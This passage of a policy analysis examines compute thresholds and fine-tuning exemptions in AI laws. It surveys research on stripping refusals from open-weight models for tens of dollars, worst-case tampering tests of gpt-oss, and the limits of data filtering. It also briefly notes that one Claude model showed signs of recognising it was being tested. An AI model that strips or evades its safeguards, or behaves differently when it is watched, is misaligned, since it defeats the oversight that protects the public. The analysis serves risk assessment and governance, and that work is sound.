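| SAFE AI Act | The original developer and government evaluators | The original developer, if liability covers modified copies and requested malware; otherwise anyone a court finds negligent |
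| MONITOR Act | The original developer, an independent verifier and the licensing authority | Probably anyone a court finds negligent |

The veterinary firm knows the most about its own changes and could test them before selling the software. The July FRONTIER Act would probably not require it to. Under the other two proposals, its duties would depend on whether a cheaply modified copy counts as a new model.

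## What cheap fine-tuning does to a model's safeguards

Removing a model's safeguards is cheap and can make the model much more dangerous. This weakens the case for a spending threshold for fine-tuning, which depends on cheap projects adding little danger. Researchers have repeatedly trained the refusals out of released models for far less than any exemption threshold. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at perhaps tens of dollars, even for models with some resistance to such training.

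SB 1047's $10 million threshold is 200,000 times the cost of a $50 attack. The EU rule's lowest threshold, about $33,000 for people who modify the smallest general-purpose models, is about 660 times the cost. Lowering the thresholds wouldn't solve the problem, because a threshold low enough to cover the attacker would also cover the veterinary firm, whose project cost $4,200, and nearly everyone else who fine-tunes a model.

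### Abilities the base model already has

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves most of the underlying knowledge in its weights. Williams and colleagues note that fine-tuning can undo the refusals while largely preserving the model's capabilities.

Suppose two people each spend $50 removing refusals. One starts with a model that knows about as much virology as a school textbook, and the other with a model that can correct a specialist's experiment. Their budgets are identical, but only the second person ends up with something dangerous. Spending $5 million on the same job would hardly change either result, because a model that refuses nothing has no refusals left to remove. (A larger budget can also add new abilities, which is a separate problem.)

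The danger therefore depends on the base model, and base models are improving. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, also cite evidence that the gap between a model's dangerous abilities with and without safeguards widens as models get larger. Z.ai and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI produced the framework jointly.

According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Once one person has done this to a model, someone with no technical skill can download the result without paying for any fine-tuning.

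*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that standard evaluations often miss safeguards that a fine-tuner has weakened by accident. The veterinary firm could test its model thoroughly on kidney disease and never learn that the model had stopped refusing requests for malware.

There is more evidence that safeguards are easy to remove than that removing them has caused harm. In early 2025 Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to trace an injury to a modification. Images are an exception. Casper and colleagues report that modified open models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. As of July 2025, Özcan and colleagues knew of no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, though they argued that this did not prove safety while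 the models kept improving. They are right, but without such cases, the argument for worrying about catastrophes depends mostly on tests of what models can do.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the most informative of these tests before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Developers of earlier open models had typically measured how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, instead asked how dangerous the larger gpt-oss model could become if a skilled attacker removed its refusals and trained it further in biology or hacking. They assumed the attacker could spend millions of dollars on computing, and asked whether the modified model would be more dangerous than what attackers could already get.

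The comparison models were o3, a closed OpenAI model, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. On OpenAI's internal scale for dangerous abilities, a "High" rating in biology means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had rated o3 below High in both biology and hacking.

Fine-tuning reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without damaging its general abilities. After further training in each field, it compared with the other models as follows:

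| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
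| Four outside biology tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, the only one tested |
| Professional hacking contests | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated computer networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

The one-point lead over o3 means little because the two models were very close. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind o3 in the same area, perhaps because it uses results for a different version of the model.

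OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model had not reached High capability in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities available from open models but would not significantly advance them, and OpenAI released gpt-oss.

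The written biology questions show why a developer should remove a model's refusals before judging what it can do. Human experts score about 20% on them. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts. A regulator who looked only at the released version would have concluded that the model had no ability in this area.

On the hacking tests, by contrast, extra training produced only a slight improvement that could have been chance. The original model had never refused these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. A determined attacker gained little because the original model wasn't good enough, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly and giving up too soon.

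The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models, which made gpt-oss look worse by comparison because the others would probably have scored higher with fine-tuning. But they may also have made gpt-oss look safer than it was by using fairly small training sets, simple tools, and mostly harmless questions in place of real attacks. The researchers worked for the company that wanted to release the model, although outside specialists at the non-profit SecureBio helped run some of the biology tests.

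The attacker's assumed seven-figure budget was far more than $50, but at most a third of the roughly $30 million of outside fine-tuning for which SB 1047 would have held the original developer responsible.

The reassuring result also applies only to a model from August 2025. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. They wanted developers to consider a model's absolute danger as well as its marginal risk, since small increases in risk add up.

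### A recommendation that few developers follow

During the debate over SB 1047, Mowshowitz argued that developers should test their models on the assumption that safeguards would fail. By 2026 this was close to standard advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, says developers of open-weight models should do extra testing before release because others can fine-tune away the protections. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) agrees that a worst-case assessment must consider malicious fine-tuning, but adds that it is still unclear how to do this rigorously.

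Tse and colleagues turn the advice into a rule for release decisions. They would judge an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could extract from it, and would set a lower threshold of measured ability for calling it dangerous than for a closed model, whose developer can still monitor its users.

Casper and colleagues checked the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open language models of 2025 and found that only OpenAI described testing how its model behaved after someone had tampered with it. The other nine developers may have run such tests without reporting them, and practice may have improved since the review ended in October 2025.

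Z.ai has changed its approach somewhat. In its report on GLM-4.5, one of the ten models, it mentioned no tampering tests and no staged release. In August 2026 it released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing the risk of misuse. Selected security partners tested the model first. Z.ai then widened access and offered an API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this as an example for others, but they don't mention fine-tuning the model as an attacker would.

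### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

If fine-tuning removes refusals so easily, a developer can instead try to keep the model from learning dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of training text. One model learned from unfiltered text, while the others learned only from what remained after a filter removed documents related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents, including a good deal of harmless biology.

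The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models remained substantially resistant through 10,000 steps, or rounds of adjustments to the weights. That was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. The filtered models also did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

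An original developer can afford to filter its training data. Filtering used less than 1% of the compute needed for training and took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips. Renting those chips for that long would cost roughly $8,000 to $10,000 at October 2026 prices. If the cost grew in proportion to the amount of text, filtering the 42 trillion tokens used to train a $100 million model would cost less than $1 million.

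The attacks were much cheaper still. Each took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. At rental prices for the older H100, that comes to only $93 to $120, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could continue for thousands more steps at little extra cost. They think good training data may be the bigger obstacle. The fairly harmless research material they used and its accompanying tests cost their creators more than $200,000, and they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data. SB 1047 and the EU's rule count only computing, so spending on data would not bring the attacker closer to a threshold.

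Filtering also fails if someone supplies the missing information later. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool wouldn't need the model. That is true for a single fact but less reassuring if the task is to combine dozens of papers. A second safeguard, added after training, stopped the models from using the supplied passages. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the information.

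The experiment used small models and multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't establish that filtering would protect a model as strong as GLM-5.3. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from the training data for gpt-oss and reduced some other biology material, but Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biology abilities. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filter matter, and they note that developers rarely publish enough information to compare filters.

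They also find that filtering training data works better on whole areas of science than on tendencies such as producing toxic text. Hacking is particularly hard to filter because much of what an attacker needs to know is also useful to a defender. Removing every discussion of software flaws would probably make the model a worse programming assistant.

### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Other researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove from a finished model, or to make the model forget dangerous material. Developers often report that their methods withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples, but Casper and colleagues found that the best methods last only a few hundred fine-tuning steps when outsiders attack them.

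Tse and colleagues reported much the same in November 2026. Some methods for removing knowledge from models have failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples, which suggests that they hid the knowledge rather than erased it. Durability tests can also make safeguards look stronger than they are.

A newer method confines selected abilities to separate parts of the model during training, so that the developer can leave those parts out of the release. In principle, a company could then sell vetted biologists API access to the full model and publish a version without the dangerous parts. Researchers have demonstrated the method only at small scale.

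Even partial success, such as raising the cost of an attack from $50 to $50,000, would deter many casual users and give the original developer a better argument that it had taken reasonable care. It wouldn't stop a criminal group with money, and the attack would still cost far less than a $10 million threshold. It also wouldn't help once somebody had paid the $50,000 and posted the result.

### What the original developer can answer for

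The exemption for small fine-tuners assumes that the original developer can take responsibility for the remaining danger. When fine-tuning removes a model's refusals, the developer can do this mainly by testing before release. If the base model can't help anyone build a weapon even without refusals, thousands of copies without refusals can't either, unless someone adds new abilities. That is a good reason not to make the veterinary firm repeat the test.

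If the test reveals a serious danger, the developer has to retrain the model on filtered data or keep the weights private, at least until defenders have had time to prepare.

But a test before release can go out of date. OpenAI judged gpt-oss by the abilities it could draw out of the model in mid-2025, and people later downloaded the larger version more than three million times a month. If someone finds a better way to draw out the model's abilities, OpenAI can revise its estimate but can't withdraw those copies. Tse and colleagues accept that if a released model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, protection has to come from others, such as the sites that host it.

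The assumption fails if the original developer never runs the test. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A small developer could fine-tune that model and still qualify for an exemption based on spending, even though nobody had checked what the model could do without its refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model to cause harm. Z.ai, which publishes such models, and Concordia AI also leave the question open in their framework.

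## What a fine-tuning budget buys in capability

Someone who removes a model's refusals gets whatever abilities the base model already had. The case for exempting small spenders also assumes that a small budget adds few new abilities, which is a fair assumption about factual knowledge but a poor one about reasoning. In 2025, researchers nearly doubled a model's score on a mathematics competition by spending about $25 on computing.

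### Gains expressed as extra training

Evidence against the assumption predates SB 1047. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed ways of improving a finished model, such as fine-tuning it to use tools or having it write many answers and choosing the best. Other researchers had tested these techniques on different benchmarks, which made the results hard to compare, so Davidson and colleagues converted them into one unit, the compute-equivalent gain.

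Suppose a model trained with compute C scores 40% on a test, and fine-tuning raises its score to 55%. The gain from fine-tuning is C′ ÷ C, where C′ is the estimated training compute needed to score 55% without fine-tuning. If C is 10^24 operations and C′ is 5 × 10^24, fine-tuning raised the score on that test as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion weights that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the compute used to train the original model. On tests of factual knowledge, maths and dates, Toolformer beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. On other questions, it beat a model trained with about seven times its compute, but not GPT-3.

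The table gives five of their estimates, with the cost of the same share of compute for a base model that cost $100 million to train:

| What the fine-tuning taught | Share of original compute | Cost on a $100 million base | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a web browser and citing sources | 0.01% | $10,000 | Over 13 times on answering questions |
| Using several tools (Toolformer) | 0.1% | $100,000 | Over 20 times on facts, maths and dates |
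| Following instructions, from human examples and ratings | 0.31% | $310,000 | Over 3,900 times on following instructions; none on many language tests |
| Imitating a larger model's explanations | 2.5% | $2.5 million | About 10 times on a range of tests |
| Science and maths, from carefully cleaned text | 10% | $10 million | About 5 times on science and technical tests; over 67 times on maths |

Only the last project would have come near SB 1047's $10 million threshold. But the actual base models were much smaller than a $100 million model, and Davidson and colleagues didn't know how the gains would change with model size. They ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate.

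Users can also improve a model without training it, in ways that a limit on fine-tuning doesn't count. On many benchmarks, asking a model to reason step by step improved results as much as using more than nine times the training compute would have, although each answer then took about ten times as much compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times more than the optimal amount of compute on answers can usually replace about 99% of a model's training compute.

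Pistillo and Villalobos found a much smaller effect from fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning with 14.4% of the original training compute raised a language model's performance by about 2%, a barely noticeable improvement. For a base model that cost $100 million to train, that much fine-tuning would cost $14.4 million.

The two results are compatible because most of the large gains are narrow. Pistillo and Villalobos accept that fine-tuning can greatly improve performance on particular tasks, and they cite studies suggesting that it mostly strengthens abilities a model already has. This supports an exemption if a law aims to find models that are better at everything, but it is weaker support if the law aims to prevent catastrophes, since a model can become better at helping someone make a nerve agent without improving at unrelated tasks. Davidson and colleagues also worried about narrow improvements,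 and pointed to an experiment that connected a model to robotic equipment for synthesising chemicals.

### DeepSeek's $294,000

Reasoning models broadened the capability gains from fine-tuning. They are trained with a kind of reinforcement learning in which a model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, put the computing cost of turning DeepSeek's V3 base model into the reasoning model R1 at $294,000. Of this, $202,000 paid for R1-Zero, an experimental version trained by reinforcement learning alone. Another $10,000 went on creating examples and $82,000 on R1 itself. DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, so the additional training cost

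$294,000 ÷ $5,576,000 ≈ 5.3%

as much as the base model.

R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek also compared R1 with the finished chat version of V3:

| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 36.2% | 65.9% |
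| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| Fixing bugs in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 24.9% | 30.1% |
| General academic knowledge (MMLU) | 88.5% | 90.8% |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 86.1% | 83.3% |

The comparison probably understates what reinforcement learning added, because the chat version of V3 had been trained using an R1 model. R1 still did much better than V3 in mathematics, programming and science. It gained little on tests that mostly measure factual knowledge, and it was slightly worse at following instructions. DeepSeek's spending improved the model's ability to use knowledge already in V3, an ability that is useful in many fields, including some dangerous ones.

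### Copying the reasoning for $25

DeepSeek also fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1's help. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 after this training. A Qwen model of the same size scored only 47.0% when DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning to it directly. Training a model to imitate a stronger one also takes far less computing than reinforcement learning.

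Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, showed how few examples a developer needs. They collected 59,000 questions, selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well written, and paired them with reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. The table prices their runs at October 2026 rents:

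| Training examples | Chip-hours | Cost | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 0 | $0 | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| The selected 1,000 | 7 | $19 to $25 | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| All 59,000 | 394 | $1,080 to $1,390 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so these scores represent 8, 15 and 16 correct answers. The team raised the smaller-budget model's score to 17 without more training by making it reason longer before it answered.

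The first $25 of fine-tuning added seven correct answers, and the next $1,000 or so added one. A model trained on a thousand randomly chosen examples got 11 answers right (36.7%), despite a similar amount of training. The quality of the examples mattered more than the amount spent, and a spending threshold doesn't measure the quality of the examples.

### What the cheap figures leave out

The largest omission is the base model. Qwen2.5-32B has about 32.5 billion weights, and Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, so the training took roughly

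6 × (3.25 × 10^10) × (1.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 operations,

or $3.5 million at $1 per 10^18. The s1 team got the result for nothing. It also didn't pay to develop Gemini, which wrote the reasoning.

The cost of a final training run also leaves out earlier attempts. DeepSeek's figure for V3, for example, excludes previous research and experiments with different designs and data. Casper and colleagues would count discarded training runs, data preparation, and the training of a developer's own teacher model. They would exclude open models that a developer downloads free from someone else, because other developers can get them too. Under their rules, the s1 team would have to count its experiments and an estimate for its use of Gemini, but not Qwen. Even if those costs came to 1,000 times the cost of the final run, the project would have cost only about $25,000.

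V3's total cost leaves out R1, the model that taught it. This omission may matter less than Casper and colleagues suggested before DeepSeek published R1's cost. If the version of R1 that taught V3 cost about as much as the published version, including it would raise the total by only 5%. Failed runs and earlier research are probably a bigger omission, but DeepSeek hasn't said how much they cost.

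Whether to include those costs depends on what a regulator wants to know. The full cost is the better measure of what it takes to invent a method, but once the method is published, the next developer can skip most of the failed experiments. The s1 team released its data, code and model, so anyone could repeat the work for close to $25 or download the finished model. The lower figure is therefore often the better guide to how many people could produce a dangerous model.

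### Biology and hacking

Few developers have published the cost of fine-tuning a model for dangerous abilities together with the base model used and the measured gain. OpenAI has come closest with its work on gpt-oss, which assumed an attacker with millions of dollars. Extra training barely improved the model's hacking, and much of the gain in biology came from removing refusals.

The apparent conflict with s1 comes from the difference in base models. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had little training in long reasoning, so fine-tuning could easily improve it. OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning, and anyone who downloaded it got those gains for free. A specialised set of examples couldn't fix its remaining weaknesses in hacking, such as poor time management.

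Adding knowledge that a model lacks is also expensive. After the $100 attacks, models trained on filtered data still performed well below unfiltered models in biology, and suitable text may cost far more than the computing. Someone with $25 can probably improve how a model reasons about virology it has already learned, but can't teach it the subject.

Hacking seems more likely than biology to follow the pattern seen in mathematics. A computer can often check within seconds whether an attack on a test system worked, so a developer can run the millions of attempts that reinforcement learning needs. Checking a laboratory procedure can take a skilled technician days. The gpt-oss results are a reason for caution about this prediction, but they come from a 2025 model.

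By 2026, the easiest way to get a better hacking model was to wait for the next open-weight release, since open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 were free to download and only months behind the best closed ones. Cursor's work on Composer 2.5 suggests that improving a strong 2026 base model can take far more compute than training it did. But Cursor was trying to build one of the best coding models available, and a criminal may not need one that good.

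### Compute as a first filter

Even if the amount spent on fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much capability it adds, a law can still use the base model's training compute to identify models worth worrying about. Heim and Koessler make the best case for this. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested, and a cloud provider can help verify the amount without learning the developer's secrets.

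They would use compute only to select models for closer examination. A model above the threshold would go through evaluations, and the results would determine which precautions its developer had to take. The developer should be able to drop any precautions a regulator had imposed in advance if the model turned out to be harmless.

Heim and Koessler acknowledge that improvements made after pretraining can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They still recommend leaving fine-tuning out of the compute count, partly because it uses so little compute that including it would hardly change the total. If a model is trained with 10^26 operations and fine-tuned with another 1%, the total rises to 1.01 × 10^26, but on some tests the model may perform as if the total were 5 × 10^26 or more. Including the 1% would complicate the count without making it any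 better at detecting the improvement.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, rejected the approach in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will probably miss the risks it was meant to catch. She pointed out that Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion weights, outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion and came out seven months earlier. Using the rule of thumb, their training compute was:

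- Falcon 180B: 6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 operations
- Llama 3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 operations

The better model had used about a fifth as much training compute as Falcon. Falcon was a weak model for its size, so the comparison exaggerates the usual rate of progress. Hooker, quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, also wrote that compute thresholds "completely ignored" many improvements that don't add to training compute.

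Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised relevant problems but given too little attention to what compute thresholds are for. In their view, a first filter doesn't have to measure risk accurately, because the evaluations do that afterwards. This is a good answer when the filter selects a harmless model, since the developer only has to do some extra testing, but if the filter misses a dangerous model, no evaluation follows to correct the mistake. Their argument therefore depends on setting the threshold low enough that dangerous models rarely fall below it.

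### Frontier models below 10^26

The usual American threshold, 10^26 operations, is no longer that low. The clearest evidence is Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models fell below it. Kaplan, its chief science officer, explained in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure, reports that some of the models below the threshold advanced the frontier, and that many took far less compute than the threshold. Kaplan thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations on a single training run.

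He thinks compute remains essential because companies need huge amounts for experiments and for producing training data. A threshold on the final run doesn't count most of that compute.

Kaplan also published figures that separate pretraining from later training. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. Anthropic measures overall ability with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The two companies' loss figures are on different scales.

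| Company | Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, yet o3 scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 had a much better pretraining result than o3 but scored 12 points lower. For comparison, Anthropic's models gained 9.5 points between Fable 5, from June 2026, and Fable 5.2, the strongest model it has released. Training after pretraining can therefore produce large improvements across many benchmarks at once. This is strong evidence against treating it as a minor adjustment. Kaplan gave no costs, so the figures don't show whether a downstream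 developer could afford similar gains.

The 10^26 threshold may still cover the strongest models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN on LessWrong, noted that Anthropic's statement applies only to most of its 2026 models, so the Mythos and Fable models could have used more. He also supposed that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods were three times as efficient. The next developer could then match it with about 10^26 operations, right at the threshold.

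### Derivatives of models that don't count

SB 1047's fine-tuning rule applied only to derivatives of models above 10^26 operations. Suppose company A trained a model in 2025 with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and company B used better methods in 2026 to train an equally capable one with 3 × 10^25. Both publish their weights, and under SB 1047 the results would be:

| What happens next | Starting from A's model | Starting from B's model |
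|---|---|---|
| Someone spends $4,200 fine-tuning it | A must have taken reasonable care | Nobody has duties |
| Someone spends $40 million fine-tuning it | The fine-tuner becomes a developer | Nobody has duties |

The rule would have treated equally dangerous copies differently because B's engineers were more efficient. As methods improve, more base models will resemble B's. An exemption for small modifications will then cover all modifications, and the rule will no longer cover the original developer either. New York's original distillation clause had a similar weakness.

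Such a rule might also encourage developers to build models in a riskier way. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards smaller base models with very intensive reinforcement learning. A threshold that exempts smaller base models gives downstream developers who want to avoid regulation a similar incentive. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic scored four recent models for misbehaviour in automated tests, where a lower score is better. Haiku 5.5, which has the smallest base, scored 3.19, and Fable 5.2, which has the largest, scored 2.67. Kaplan called this preliminary because Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of recognising that it was being tested.

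Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a large-developer threshold of 10^25 operations instead. That would bring company B's model back under the rules, but only for a while.

### How a fixed threshold ages

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continues, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take

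10^26 ÷ 6^t operations

after t years. Epoch AI's estimate that a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year lowers the cost further, so the same capability becomes about nine times cheaper annually (6 × 1.49 ≈ 8.9).

| Years from now | Compute needed for the same capability | Cost with chip prices unchanged | Cost if chips also improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $100 million | $100 million |
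| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $17 million | $11 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $2.8 million | $1.3 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $460,000 | $140,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would offset about 15 months of this progress. Heim and Koessler expected compute to become a worse guide gradually, which would have given regulators time to adjust. Sixfold a year is too fast for a legislature that revisits a law every few years. The July FRONTIER Act would have let its regulator raise the threshold but not lower it.

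There are also reasons to raise a threshold. Heim and Koessler mention that regulators may learn models of a certain size are safe, and that cheaper computing brings smaller companies within the rules. Society may also get better at defending itself. A regulator would have to weigh these reasons against improvements in algorithms, which favor a lower threshold, and could reasonably lower it one year and raise it another.

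The sixfold estimate may not apply to fine-tuning. It describes how much less compute developers need to reach a given capability, mostly because of better ways to build whole models, whereas fine-tuning starts with a finished one. If the same arithmetic did apply, fine-tuning would become nine times cheaper each year. In two years, $10 million would buy as much as $800 million buys now, and SB 1047's threshold would soon have exempted almost everyone.

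One reason is that many new methods bring little or no benefit to small training runs and more as compute increases, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A technique that makes a 10^26 run three times as efficient might do nothing for the veterinary firm's 4.2 × 10^21 run.

Extra compute may also add little capability. The s1 team's larger run used 56 times as much compute as its smaller one, and the resulting model answered one more competition question correctly. A method that made fine-tuning six times as efficient would have helped the team very little, because they weren't short of compute. Better examples or a stronger teacher model would have helped more.

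A fine-tuner still benefits from algorithmic progress, mainly through the base model. If an open-weight developer spends the same 10^25 operations on a new model each year, and Ho and colleagues' rate holds, the model it publishes in two years will be as capable as one that would take 3.6 × 10^26 operations with today's methods. The veterinary firm can then fine-tune that model for another $4,200. Models fine-tuned for less than a fixed threshold will therefore become more capable, even if fine-tuning itself never becomes more efficient.

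### Measuring the model instead

One alternative is "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for how efficiently a developer used them. Heim and Koessler consider it a better guide to risk than raw compute but much harder to measure. For fine-tuning, the adjustment would have to reflect the quality of the training examples and the teacher model, and nobody has a reliable formula for doing so.

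OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss to help decide when companies should slow down. Kaplan finds it useful for predicting how capable a model will be, but not as a limit on its own. The figures for Claude and GPT show that it doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. Companies could also make their pretraining loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers don't choose a model for it, whereas to lower a score for overall ability they would have to sell a worse product or lie.

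Pretraining loss would be even less useful for modified models. If a downstream developer spends $294,000 on reinforcement learning for a base model, the pretraining loss on record is still the original developer's. Kaplan wants companies to keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add tests of the finished model's general and dangerous abilities. Those tests could detect what a fine-tuner had added, whether the fine-tuner spent $25 or $25 million. But someone would have to run them on the modified model, and exemptions for small fine-tuners are meant to avoid that expense.

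## Five fine-tuning projects tested against each rule

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, which cost $200 million at $1 per 10^18 operations. Five unrelated developers download it. One spends $1,000 training it to stop refusing requests. Another spends $6 million on distillation, cutting the model down to a smaller version and training that version on the original's answers. The other three spend $15 million, $40 million and $80 million on further training.

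The table shows whether each developer would have duties for its new model if every rule were in force, the developer had trained nothing else, and it knew how much compute the base model took to train.

| Project | Operations | Share of base model's compute | SB 1047 | EU one-third rule | RAISE Act as first passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to remove safeguards | 10^21 | 0.0005% | No | No | No | No |
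| $6 million of distillation | 6 × 10^24 | 3% | No | No | No | No |
| $15 million of further training | 1.5 × 10^25 | 7.5% | No | No | No | No |
| $40 million of further training | 4 × 10^25 | 20% | Yes | No | No | No |
| $80 million of further training | 8 × 10^25 | 40% | Yes | Yes | No | No |

None of the rules covers the $1,000 project, which could be the most dangerous of the five if the base model had a serious ability that its refusals kept people from using.

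SB 1047 exempts the $15 million project because it falls short on compute, using only half of the required 3 × 10^25 operations.

The $6 million project would have produced a frontier model under the New York State Senate's June 2025 text, but its developer would have spent far too little to have any duties under it. In the EU, the result depends on how the smaller model began. If it began as a cut-down copy of the base model, it is presumably a modification, and 3% is far below the one-third threshold. If the developer had spent the same $6 million training from random weights, it would have made a new general-purpose model and owed the EU's basic duties.

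The EU's limit for this base model is about $67 million. A developer that couldn't find or estimate the base model's compute would have to use the $3.3 million fallback. Every project except the $1,000 one exceeds that amount.

SB 53 covers only developers that use more than 10^26 operations themselves, so even the $80 million project would need another $20 million of compute to reach the threshold. New York now has the same test. A company that carried out the three largest projects in succession on the same model would use 1.35 × 10^26 operations and become a frontier developer.

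*More on SB 53*, a Substack post, notes that the transparency report requirement also covers a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, and raises the question of who must have modified it. Probably nobody has to publish a report for the $80 million project, because the fine-tuner isn't a frontier developer and the original developer didn't release the modified version.

### Counting fine-tuning above 15%

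Pistillo and Villalobos wrote their proposal for President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. The order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations but left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. A company could have trained a model to just below the threshold and then fine-tuned it past that point without reporting. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning compute only if it exceeded 15% of the compute used to train the model, to separate ordinary fine-tuning from retraining that is merely labeled fine-tuning.

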